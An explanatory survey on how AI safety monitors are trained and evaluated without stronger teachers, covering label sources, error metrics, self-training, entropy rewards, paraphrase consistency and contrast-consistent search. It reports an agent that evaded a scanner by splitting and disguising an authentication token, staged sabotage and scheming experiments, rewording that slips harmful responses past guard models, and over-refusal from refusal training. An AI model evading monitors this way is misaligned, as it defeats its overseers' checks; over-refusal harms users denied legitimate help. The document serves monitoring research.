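# Training AI safety monitors without a stronger teacher

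## What a safety monitor learns from, and how it is judged

A safety monitor is a model or classifier that reads another AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and scores how likely they are to be harmful. Developers use monitors on chatbots, to catch dangerous instructions before a user sees them, and on agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files and operate other software with little supervision. A monitor can be a prompted large language model or a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the system it watches. A prompt can convey part of what counts as harm, and the monitor learns the rest from examples labelled "harmful" or "harmless". Those labels can come from a more capable model, a less capable supervisor or the monitor's own judgements. Researchers disagree about how good a monitor each source can produce, and the question matters most when no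 more capable model exists.

Laboratories already rely on monitors in deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes why the company paused internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. In one incident, a scanner blocked the model because a command contained an authentication token. The model split the token into two fragments, disguised them, and reassembled the token when the program ran. Each step could pass as acceptable on its own. OpenAI then added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory, the record of everything the agent has done so far. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue after a false alarm. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the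 misses to be minor. It did not report a detection rate or false alarm rate, or describe what the monitor had learned from.

### Ten shell commands

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses records from an earlier experiment called Ctrl-Z. In that experiment, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, worked through computer administration tasks by issuing bash commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The model did the task faithfully in some runs, but in others the experimenters had it try to download and run a dummy malware file while appearing to do the task.

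The monitor was Llama 3.1, an open language model, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Its prompt contained the task description, a sequence of ten commands, and advice to ignore comments and variable names, which could be misleading, and to treat any encoding or decoding as suspicious. The prompt ended with the question of whether the sequence was suspicious, Yes or No. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the monitor can score a sequence without writing an answer. The score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No", and an operator can choose a threshold above which to flag a session.

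Used like this, the monitor needs no labels. Labels are needed to improve on the prompt, by fine-tuning the model or fitting a classifier to its activations, and to test whether the monitor works. Canavan and colleagues had true labels because the attacks were staged. After filtering, they had 3,438 sequences across 157 tasks, with about two safe sequences for each malicious one.

A monitor can also learn the wrong thing from staged data, even if every label is correct. In 58% of the safe sequences, a weaker backup model had written at least one of the commands, but it had written none in the malicious sequences. A classifier trained on these labels could gain accuracy by recognizing the backup model's style, which has nothing to do with malware.

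### Why labels are the difficulty

Ordinary logs contain few examples of real harm. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) wanted examples of scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues a goal its operators would reject. Frontier models seldom do this unprompted, so the researchers gave agents secret malicious side tasks, such as inserting a backdoor while setting up cloud infrastructure, and automatically checked whether the sabotage had worked. They discarded the roughly 49% of sabotage runs that failed. This keeps the labels clean, but the test therefore contains no failed attempts, which an operator would presumably also want to know about.

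Experts can label real or realistic logs, but the work involved limits how many they can cover. For *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), professional penetration testers (people whom companies hire to attack their own systems) reviewed 4,897 actions by security agents and marked those that strayed outside the permitted targets. Only 7.7% did, although the tasks tempted agents to stray. The experts' agreement had a Fleiss kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity. That is substantial, but they still disagreed too often for their labels to serve as a fixed standard, and the actions came from just 100 trajectories. *HACKTRACE* (2026), a study of coding agents that take illegitimate shortcuts, has 173,561 trajectories. A human audit, assisted by a language model, agreed with the final labels 97% of the time, which is reassuring, but it covered only 305 trajectories,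 less than 0.2% of the total.

People may also be unable to judge the work at all. Canavan and colleagues point to earlier research in which language models trained on human approval produced false claims that people rated highly, and they expect human feedback to become less reliable as models take on more complex work. Fatigue makes this worse. Caldwell and colleagues note that people whom an agent asks to approve every action soon approve without understanding, much as computer users click through security warnings. Labels collected that way do not show that anyone evaluated the action.

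### Three sources of labels

The first alternative to human labels is a teacher, a more capable model that labels examples, explains them or writes new ones. The argument for using one is that it recognises harm that the student (the model in training) would miss, and that training can pass this ability on. Storf and colleagues used the method without a clear gap in capability between the generators and the monitors. They gave frontier models a written definition of scheming and had them generate 2,000 transcripts, half of them scheming. Each transcript's label came from the instructions given to its generator. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote some of the transcripts and was also one of the candidate monitors, so the case for trusting the labels rested more on the generators knowing their instructions than on their having better judgement.

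A weak supervisor is a less capable model or person whose imperfect labels train a stronger student. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) describes this as eliciting strong capabilities with weak supervision, meaning that the student already has the relevant knowledge and flawed labels are enough to bring it out. If so, the student can outperform its supervisor, and researchers measure how much of the performance gap between the supervisor and a model trained on true labels the student closes. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, use "weak-to-strong monitoring" differently, to mean a weaker model watching a stronger agent. The weak model there is the monitor, and the term doesn't specify who labelled its training data.

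The third source is the model itself. A self-supervised monitor trains on labels from its own model's judgements. This approach assumes that the model already represents harm well enough for its more confident or more consistent judgements to serve as labels. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example with guard models, which are monitors that check a chatbot's responses. One guard scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 for safety and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41, though both are refusals. The researchers collected paraphrases of each response, combined the guard's own scores for them into a single target, and trained the guard to give every paraphrase that score. Another model wrote the paraphrases, but the training used no outside safety labels.

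### Error rates and AUROC

Once an operator has set a threshold, two rates describe a monitor's mistakes. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful cases it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and cannot reduce either.

What a given false positive rate means in practice depends on how rare harm is. Take a hypothetical monitor that catches 90% of harmful cases, and run it on 100,000 cases:

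| Harmful share of cases | False positive rate | Harmful cases caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.7% | 5% | 6,930 | 4,615 | 60% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 90 | 50 | 64% |

The first row uses the rate of violations in ScopeJudge. The monitor in the second row is just as good, but 98 of every 100 flags are false alarms. The last column is precision, and some studies report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In ScopeJudge, the agreement among experts corresponds to an F1 of 0.78, and the best of eight language models reached 0.66.

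Operators often rely on the flag rate, the share of all traffic that a monitor flags, because they can measure it without labels. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that Anthropic trained on synthetic data to guard its Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial, against 0.38% for its predecessor. When harm is very rare, nearly all traffic is harmless, so the false positive rate can hardly exceed the flag rate. The flag rate doesn't measure how much harm gets through, and estimating that requires labelled attacks. How many false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on what happens after a flag. In an intermediate version of the system, a first classifier that used little compute sent about 10% of traffic to a better one.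 That rate would be far too high if each flag meant a refusal.

Researchers compare monitors without fixing a threshold by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold and taking the area under the curve, called the AUROC. It equals the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a monitor gives three malicious command sequences suspicion scores of 9, 6 and 4, and gives four safe ones 5, 3, 2 and 1. The malicious sequence scores higher in eleven of the twelve malicious-safe pairs, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

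AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the proportion of harmful cases. This makes it convenient for comparing studies, but a monitor can score highly by performing well at false positive rates too high for practical use. Storf and colleagues therefore used a partial AUROC, which counts only the part of the curve where the false positive rate is below 20%, and rescaled it so that guessing gives 0.1 and perfection gives 1. Monitors they selected using their two synthetic datasets scored 0.853 and 0.866 on the realistic test. This range of false positive rates is still generous, because at its upper end a monitor flags one harmless session in five.

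### Calibration and entropy

A monitor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often sessions are harmful. About 90% of the sessions it scores at 0.9, for example, should be harmful. If 200 sessions score about 0.9 and only 120 are harmful, the monitor is overconfident by 0.3 at that score. Expected calibration error is the average of these gaps across all score bands, weighted by the number of sessions in each. Ben-Levi and colleagues list four persistent failures of current agent monitors: missed attacks, partial detections, acceptance of false innocent explanations, and calibration errors in suspicion scores.

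A monitor can rank sessions well without being calibrated, and a monitor calibrated on one dataset may not be calibrated on another. Suppose half the sessions in a test set are harmful, and a score of 0.9 is calibrated there, meaning odds of 9 to 1 that a session is harmful. If only one session in a thousand is harmful and nothing else changes, the same score means odds of 9 to 999, a probability below 1%, even though the AUROC stays the same.

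Entropy measures how spread out a model's probabilities are, with no reference to the truth. The formula is H = −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over the possible answers. With logarithms to base 2, a monitor that puts 0.99 on "Yes" and 0.01 on "No" has

H = −(0.99 log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01) ≈ 0.014 + 0.066 ≈ 0.08 bits.

At 0.6 and 0.4 the figure is

H = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4) ≈ 0.442 + 0.529 ≈ 0.97 bits,

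close to the maximum of 1 bit at an even split. In the shell-command case, where the score is the natural log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No", these two judgements correspond to scores of about 4.6 and 0.4.

Entropy is appealing for self-training because a developer can compute it without labels. The developer can keep the monitor's low-entropy judgements as pseudo-labels, which are predictions treated as true labels. But a monitor that puts 0.99 on "Yes" has an entropy of 0.08 bits whether the session is harmful or harmless. To find out how often such confident judgements are wrong, the developer has to check calibration, which requires the true labels they were trying to do without.

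### Monitors, refusal training and reward models

Much of the research on these label sources concerns two kinds of model related to monitors. The first is a model trained to refuse. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking describes training its reasoning models to follow the company's policies and to resist attempts to get around them. This training changes how the system doing the work behaves, whereas a monitor reports on that system without changing it. A model can represent a request as dangerous and still comply, so refusals depend both on whether the model recognises harm and on whether it acts on that recognition. Refusals may therefore rise without any improvement in recognition. There is reason to want a monitor even when such training seems to succeed. Storf and colleagues argue that training against scheming might remove the behaviour or might teach the model to hide it, and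 that developers cannot yet reliably tell which has happened.

The other similar kind of model is the reward model, which scores the quality of responses so that a second model can learn to produce higher-scoring ones. Reward models and monitors share some weaknesses. Pinneri and Louizos cite findings that reward models respond to length and style, as guard models respond to phrasing. Reward models are usually tested on an easier task in one respect, which is to pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Guessing gets half of these right, and no threshold is involved. A monitor has to score unrelated sessions on one scale, and nearly all of them are harmless, so accuracy on paired comparisons gives little idea of its false positive rate.

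## Training on the model's own confident outputs

A developer with a working monitor and a large store of unlabelled sessions can have the monitor label the sessions and then train it on those labels, a method called self-training. This requires only computing time, can cover every session in the logs, and doesn't need a supervisor who can judge the work better than the monitor can, so it would still be available for systems more capable than any existing teacher. The best argument for self-training is that a language model may already contain more information about harm than its answers reflect. A monitor that detects malware in nine phrasings of a command but misses it in the tenth has learned the relevant pattern but applies it inconsistently. Whether self-training can correct this inconsistency depends on how the developer processes the monitor's predictions before training on them.

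### Why unaltered predictions teach nothing

Suppose a monitor gives a session a probability p of being harmful, and the developer uses p itself as the training target, known as a soft label. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, compares that target with the monitor's current output q:

L = −[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)].

Let z be the monitor's log-odds, which served as the suspicion score in the shell-command case. The slope of the loss is then dL/dz = q − p. Because the monitor being trained also supplied the label, q equals p, so the slope is zero and the update changes no parameters. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) gives the general result that a model minimises the loss on its own soft labels, whatever the data.

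Dropping the less confident sessions doesn't help, because the slope is still zero on every session that remains. Drawing a random "Yes" or "No" label with the monitor's own probabilities doesn't help either, because "Yes" comes up a share p of the time and the pushes cancel on average. To get a training signal, the developer has to sharpen the predictions towards one answer, select some of the model's sampled outputs over others, or combine several predictions into a target that differs from the individual ones. For example, with a "hard" label of 1, the slope becomes q − 1, so a monitor that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 gets a push of 0.2 towards "Yes".

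Even training a model on its own hard labels can leave all its decisions unchanged. The model already agrees with those labels, so it can reduce the loss just by scaling up its scores, which makes it more confident. Kumar and colleagues therefore add regularisation, meaning any constraint that keeps a model from fitting its labels this way.

The researchers tested both ingredients, hard labels and regularisation, on images of handwritten digits rotated in small steps up to 60 degrees. A classifier trained on labelled, nearly upright digits got 32% of the most rotated ones right. The researchers had it label slightly more rotated digits, retrained it on those labels, and repeated this up to the largest angles. Accuracy rose to 88% without new human labels. When they skipped the intermediate angles and self-trained directly on the most rotated digits, accuracy was 33%. In a separate run to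 isolate the effect of each ingredient, accuracy was 84% with hard labels and regularisation, 44% with soft labels, and 46% with hard labels but no regularisation. Soft labels did slightly better than no adaptation, probably because the networks trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network and so makes its outputs differ slightly from its earlier ones.

The rotated digits are about the best evidence there is for self-training, but they also show that it succeeds only if the classifier is already right about most of the examples it labels. Kumar and colleagues prove that errors can otherwise compound. One round of self-training can double a classifier's loss even if the data do not change, and if the data shift gradually, the loss can grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

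### Pseudo-labels and entropy minimisation

*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) gave hard labels from a model's own predictions their current name. Lee trained a network on labelled and unlabelled digits together, and at every update treated the network's most probable class for each unlabelled digit as the true label. Pseudo-labels cut the error rate from 8.6% to 5.0% with 600 labelled digits, and from 21.9% to 16.2% with 100. Their weight started at zero and rose gradually during training, because early predictions are poor and too much weight on them disturbs learning from the true labels.

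Entropy minimisation is older. Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, proposed training a classifier to fit its labelled examples while also keeping its predictions on unlabelled examples low in entropy. The quantity to maximise is

Σ log P(y | x) − λH,

where the sum runs over the labelled examples, H is the average entropy on the unlabelled ones, and λ sets how much the unlabelled data count. Researchers who train students on a weaker supervisor's labels have used a related term, the auxiliary confidence loss, alongside those labels.

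Lee describes pseudo-labelling as in effect equivalent to entropy minimisation. The two do push a model the same way, though not equally hard. The table gives the size of the push on a two-answer monitor's log-odds, with natural logarithms:

| Probability of the favoured answer | Soft label | Hard label | Hard label, kept only above 0.95 | Entropy minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |
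| 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.97 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Plain hard labels produce the largest updates on the monitor's least confident judgements, so developers usually set a confidence threshold. Every update in the table is towards the monitor's current answer, and its size is the same whether that answer is right or wrong.

Accuracy can still improve because the classifier applies one set of parameters to all examples, so making it more confident about clear cases also moves the boundary that decides the unclear ones. This helps if the cluster assumption holds, meaning that examples of each class bunch together with few in between. Lowering entropy then pushes the boundary into the sparse region between the bunches, where it should be. In Lee's experiment, the average entropy on unlabelled digits fell from 0.035 to 0.007, and entropy on unseen test digits also fell.

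Handwritten digits cluster in this way, but harmful and harmless sessions may not. Someone hiding an attack tries to make each action look ordinary, as OpenAI's model did when it split an authentication token into two innocuous fragments. If the disguise works, the attack falls inside the harmless cluster. Grandvalet and Bengio report that weighting the unlabelled data gives some protection when the cluster assumption fails, since a developer can lower λ and rely more on the true labels. A self-supervised monitor can't be protected this way because it has no true labels.

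The best-known modern recipe combines a threshold with deliberate distortion. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, show an image classifier a lightly altered picture, such as one flipped or shifted. If the top class has a probability of at least 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label, and the classifier must then predict it from a heavily distorted version of the same picture. The loss for one unlabelled picture is

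1[max q ≥ 0.95] × H(ŷ, q′),

where q is the prediction on the lightly altered picture, ŷ its most probable class, q′ the prediction on the distorted picture, and H the cross-entropy between them. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Few predictions pass the threshold early in training and more do later, so the classifier gets easy examples first without anyone arranging it.

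On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, FixMatch reached 94.9% accuracy with 250 labelled pictures and 88.6% with 40. Pseudo-labelling without the distortion step got only about half the test pictures right with the same 250 labels. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training the classifier to give the same answer when a picture is distorted. This works because a flipped or discoloured picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. Few changes to a shell command preserve its meaning as reliably, since altering one character can make a harmless command destructive.

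Thresholds are also less reliable when harm is rare. If a monitor is calibrated on data that are half harmful, but only one deployed session in a thousand is harmful, a deployed session that scores 0.95 has only about a 2% chance of being harmful. Nearly all the "harmful" pseudo-labels near that threshold would be wrong, and training on them would teach the monitor to repeat its false alarms with more confidence. The developer could set a much higher threshold for "harmful" than for "harmless", but choosing it properly requires some labelled sessions.

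### Majority votes

A developer can also ask the model the same question several times and use the most common answer as the pseudo-label. This applies the arithmetic of Condorcet's jury theorem (1785). Training neural networks on pooled predictions is also well established. *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2016) combined a network's predictions from different points in its training, made under different distortions of the input, and used the consensus as the target. The consensus was expected to predict the unknown label better than the network's latest output.

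Suppose the model answers a given item correctly with probability p each time, and the developer draws nine independent samples. The majority is right if at least five are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(9, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 9.

This comes to about 0.73 for p = 0.6 and about 0.27 for p = 0.4, so voting strengthens whichever answer the model tends to give. If a student learned to match these votes exactly and the developer repeated the procedure, the values for the two items would move to about 0.94 and 0.06.

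The effect of voting on overall accuracy depends on the share of items the model usually gets right. If the model is right 60% of the time on four-fifths of the items and 40% of the time on the rest, a single sample is right 56% of the time and a nine-sample vote 64%. With more samples, the vote's accuracy approaches 80%, the share of items on which the model is right more often than not. If the two kinds of item are equally common, accuracy stays at 50% however many samples the developer draws. Voting makes the model's more frequent answer more reliable whether that answer is right or wrong, so the items it usually gets right have to outnumber those it usually gets wrong.

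Voting helps when the monitor writes out its reasoning first, because different chains of reasoning can end in different verdicts, or when the wording of the question varies between samples. The Llama monitor in the shell-command test instead gives a probability for "Yes" straight away, so sampling its answer many times would only estimate a probability the developer can already read. A majority vote over many samples is then the same as a hard label.

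### Rewarding confident refusals

*Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of confidence as a training signal for safety. It involved training chatbots to refuse harmful requests rather than training a monitor. The method, Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning (SIRL), starts from the observation that models already trained for safety are more confident in their words when they refuse a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round that training) than when the jailbreak succeeds.

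The measure is the average entropy per token, a token being a word or piece of a word. At each position t in a response o of T tokens, the researchers compute the entropy of the model's probabilities over its whole vocabulary, and then average:

H̄(o | q) = (1/T) Σ H(oₜ | q, o₍<ₜ₎),

where q is the prompt and o₍<ₜ₎ is the response so far. They compared refusals with harmful responses on 1,000 jailbreak attempts:

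| Model | Mean entropy, safe | Mean entropy, harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 0.684 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.490 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.502 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.365 |

The entropy gaps are consistent, but entropy would make a poor detector. Shen and colleagues report the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest difference at any threshold between the shares of harmful and safe responses above it. It ranges from 0.303 to 0.569, so at a false positive rate of 1%, an entropy threshold could catch at most 58% of the harmful responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 31% of those from Llama-3.2-3B. A reward signal can be much noisier than that and still work, because training averages over thousands of comparisons.

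SIRL sets the reward for a response to −H̄, so the most confident response gets the highest reward. The model writes four responses to each prompt. The training algorithm scores each response by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, then makes responses with positive scores more likely. If the four entropies are 0.5, 0.6, 1.1 and 1.2, the scores are about +1.15, +0.82, −0.82 and −1.15. If the two low-entropy responses are refusals, the model learns to refuse. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model limits how much training changes it.

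The reward includes no measure of safety. If the model complies with a harmful request in all four responses, training favours the most confident compliance. This is the same problem as the 40% item in the voting example, and SIRL avoids it only to the extent that refusals are already common and confident. Refusals were common here, as the four models withstood between 83% and 96% of the attacks before training.

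Shen and colleagues combined 100 harmful requests with 20 jailbreak methods and measured the defence success rate, the percentage of attacks that the model refused. They compared SIRL with three methods that use outside judgements: supervised fine-tuning, which imitates responses that people marked as safe; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs in which one response is marked as better; and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a separate reward model.

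| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RLHF | SIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.3% | 88.3% | 98.2% | 87.8% | 99.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.6% | 86.1% | 98.1% | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 87.9% | 97.5% | 93.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% | 86.6% | 96.0% | 90.4% | 99.9% |

SIRL's lead over DPO on Llama-3.1-8B is 0.9 points, or about 18 responses out of 2,000. Its advantage in general ability is clearer. DPO cut the same model's conversational quality score from 50.0 to 31.7, while SIRL raised it to 51.9. The supervised fine-tuning runs look weak. They made Llama-3.2-3B easier to attack and cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test from 77.6% to 31.8%, so better-tuned runs might have done considerably better.

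Controls support the claim that low entropy drives the improvement. Random rewards left Llama-3.1-8B at 85.2%, and rewarding high entropy lowered it to 72.1%. Rewarding low perplexity, another measure of how predictable the response is to the model, raised it to 98.7%. The defence was weaker when attackers tuned their prompts against the trained model. Under one such attack, a random search for effective wording, the two Qwen models scored between 71% and 89%.

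Shen and colleagues also answer a common objection to self-training, that it makes a model act on what it already knows and teaches it nothing new. They argue that this would be a limitation in mathematics but may be what developers want for safety, because a well-aligned model should have strong and consistent reactions to dangerous requests. The argument is good where the model's existing reactions are right, but it doesn't cover kinds of harm that the earlier safety training missed, which are the cases where a developer would most want a better monitor.

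### The supervision behind SIRL

Shen and colleagues present SIRL as needing no external supervision, and its reward function uses none. But the confidence it rewards came from earlier training, because all four models were instruction-tuned versions that their developers had already trained to refuse. Shen and colleagues attribute the entropy gap to this safety training, which repeats a limited set of refusal templates until the model produces them with high confidence. In their token analysis, phrases such as "I cannot" have the lowest entropy, and openings such as "Certainly" are among the highest. SIRL extends the earlier safety training to prompts on which the model had wavered between refusing and complying.

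SIRL used about 15,000 prompts, without their labels, from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built for safety training. Choosing prompts from such a dataset is itself a weak form of labelling, because the developer knows that refusal will often be the right response. On everyday requests, the most predictable response might be a bland answer or an unnecessary refusal, and the same reward would favour it.

The researchers also had to judge when to stop training. They set up runs of 50 steps but report results from step 30, where they saw the best balance between safety and general ability. Further training slightly improved defence but raised the risk of refusing harmless requests. Finding that balance required test results, and therefore labels. Training on self-reward can collapse outright if it continues long enough.

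Over-refusal is the main gap in the evidence, because a model that refused everything would score 100% on defence. Shen and colleagues did not use a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the usual way to measure over-refusal. They tested mathematics, coding and conversation, where performance mostly held up, but few such prompts would trigger a refusal. They acknowledge that the model occasionally refuses benign questions as training goes on. With a weaker penalty on drift, defence rose to 99.7% while a general reasoning score fell by 5.6 points, which they read as overfitting to refusal. One of their example prompts, written by an attack program, asks how people bribe university officials, supposedly for a sociology paper. The trained model's one-sentence refusal counts as a successful defence, but a real sociologist could have sent the same message.

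The reward would not transfer directly to a monitor. In a chatbot under attack, low entropy tends to go with refusal, so rewarding low entropy mostly trains the chatbot to refuse. A monitor has low entropy whenever it is confident, whether it judges a session harmful or harmless. Rewarding confidence would reinforce both verdicts, including the wrong ones it gives when it confidently passes an attack.

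### Agreement across paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos trained monitors called guard models to score all paraphrases of a response alike. Their method uses consistency regularisation, as FixMatch does, but with paraphrases instead of distorted pictures. The important decision is how to combine the guard's own scores when they differ across paraphrases.

The obvious training targets, the mean and the median, made the guards less accurate. Training towards the mean tended to push scores up, towards "safe", and in some models no response scored below 0.25 afterwards. Such a guard will seldom give inconsistent ratings, because it rates nearly everything safe.

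Pinneri and Louizos instead choose the target based on the skew of the guard's scores across paraphrases. They convert the scores to log-odds and measure whether a few trail off to one side. If a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, the target is low, for example the 25th percentile. If a few look much less safe, the target is high, for example the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is slightly below the middle, at about the 40th percentile. The training loss is the average distance between the guard's scores and this target.

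If five paraphrases have safety scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90, their mean is 0.39, but the skew-aware target is 0.15, close to the main group. With scores of 0.10, 0.40, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, the target is 0.85. In practice, the target follows the majority, even when the majority is wrong. If the guard correctly detected harm only in the phrasing that scored 0.10 in the second set, training teaches it to miss that harm.

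The researchers tested six open guard models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters, and measured how often at least one paraphrase of a response changed the guard's verdict. Before training, this happened for under 1% of the responses that a guard had confidently called safe, and for between 36% and 75% of those it had confidently called unsafe. Several of the rates for unsafe verdicts are round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests they rest on few responses. Even so, rewording a flagged response was often enough to get it past the guard. After training, the rate for responses confidently called unsafe averaged 10% for the three larger guards and 7% for the three smaller ones.

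Pinneri and Louizos measured accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of responses with safety labels from people. They describe the average gain as about 2.5%, but this is relative to each guard's starting accuracy. In percentage points the average is about 1.6:

| Guard model | Average flip rate, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
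| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

Accuracy rose in five of six models when measured against human labels not used in training, which is evidence that a monitor can improve by learning from its own outputs. The gain is small, however, and its cause is uncertain. The target rule favours lower safety scores, so a monitor might become more accurate simply by calling more responses unsafe. Accuracy at a fixed threshold does not distinguish this from better recognition of harm, whereas a uniform shift in scores would not affect AUROC.

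The smaller ShieldGemma became much more consistent without becoming accurate. Its flips fell by 81%, the largest proportional fall, but it was still wrong about more than half of the responses. The training loss allows this, because a guard that scored every possible response at 0.9 would be perfectly consistent and have zero loss. Only the guard's existing knowledge and the limited size of the changes made in training keep it from such solutions.

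In one of the paper's examples, LLaMA Guard gave a safety score of 0.94 to the claim that women avoid computer science because it is hard, and 0.90 to a slangy paraphrase. After training, the scores were 0.44 and 0.40. The guard was consistent across the two wordings each time, but its verdict changed from safe to unsafe, so it was wrong about both wordings either before or after training.

Calibration also changed unevenly, though the training did not target it. Expected calibration error fell from 0.283 to 0.185 in the smaller LLaMA Guard, but rose from 0.047 to 0.089 in the smaller Granite Guardian, which had been the best calibrated of the six. Training would therefore have made the guard's confidence a better guide for choosing further pseudo-labels with this LLaMA Guard, but a worse one with this Granite Guardian.

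The method also depends on the paraphrases meaning the same thing. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote them and then judged whether each had kept the original meaning. On a standard test of sentence similarity, 64% of its approvals were correct at the chosen similarity level, and 83% were correct when the researchers counted only approvals given with at least 95% confidence. In one listed pair, an instruction not to let anyone in becomes an instruction to prevent unauthorised access. Those are different rules, so a guard may be right to score them differently.

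To test whether the guards had learned more than the training paraphrases, Pinneri and Louizos had responses rewritten in unfamiliar styles, including legalese and pirate talk. After training, all six guards changed their verdicts less often on responses they had confidently judged unsafe. On responses confidently judged safe, three guards changed their verdicts more often, including the larger Granite Guardian, whose rate rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. If its original verdicts were right, that guard now raises more false alarms over harmless responses in an odd style. If some were wrong, part of the increase comes from harm that the guard missed in plain English and caught in the rewritten version, which the flip rate still counts as a failure.

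## Finding labels through the model's internal agreement

Training a guard to score paraphrases alike uses agreement among its scores for versions of a single response. Agreement across different items provides more information, because the verdict on one command can inform the verdict on a similar one. Researchers use this second kind of agreement for unsupervised elicitation, which means getting a model to apply knowledge it already has to a task without giving it labels for that task.

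The case for elicitation starts from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of text. Knowing whether a statement is true helps predict what follows it, so a capable model probably represents truth internally, even when its answers are false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions. More labels from the same people would not fix this. In a companion post, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns suggests that unsupervised methods might even recover superhuman beliefs, which no human could label.

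### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues looked for truth without labels by relying on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations without changing the model.

The researchers turn a question such as "Is 22 + 59 = 237?" into a contrast pair by writing it out twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". They run the model on both versions and record its activations at the last token. The most obvious difference between the two versions is the final word. To remove its effect, they subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". The main remaining difference should be that one version is true and the other false.

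The probe converts each normalised activation φ̃ into a probability of being true,

p = σ(θ·φ̃ + b),

where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training adjusts θ and b. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, the loss for the pair is

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term measures consistency and the second confidence:

| Probe's verdict on the pair | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
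|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" is true | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.0125 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both versions are false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "No" is true | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.0125 |

The confidence term rules out a probe that gives 0.5 to every statement, which would be perfectly consistent but useless. With the confidence term alone, a probe could still label every statement false.

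The loss stays the same if "Yes" and "No" are swapped, so it can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, which requires true labels. They also describe a way to choose without labels, in principle. If the probe puts statements A and B on opposite sides, one of them is false, so "A and B" is false too, and the side where the probe puts "A and B" is the false side.

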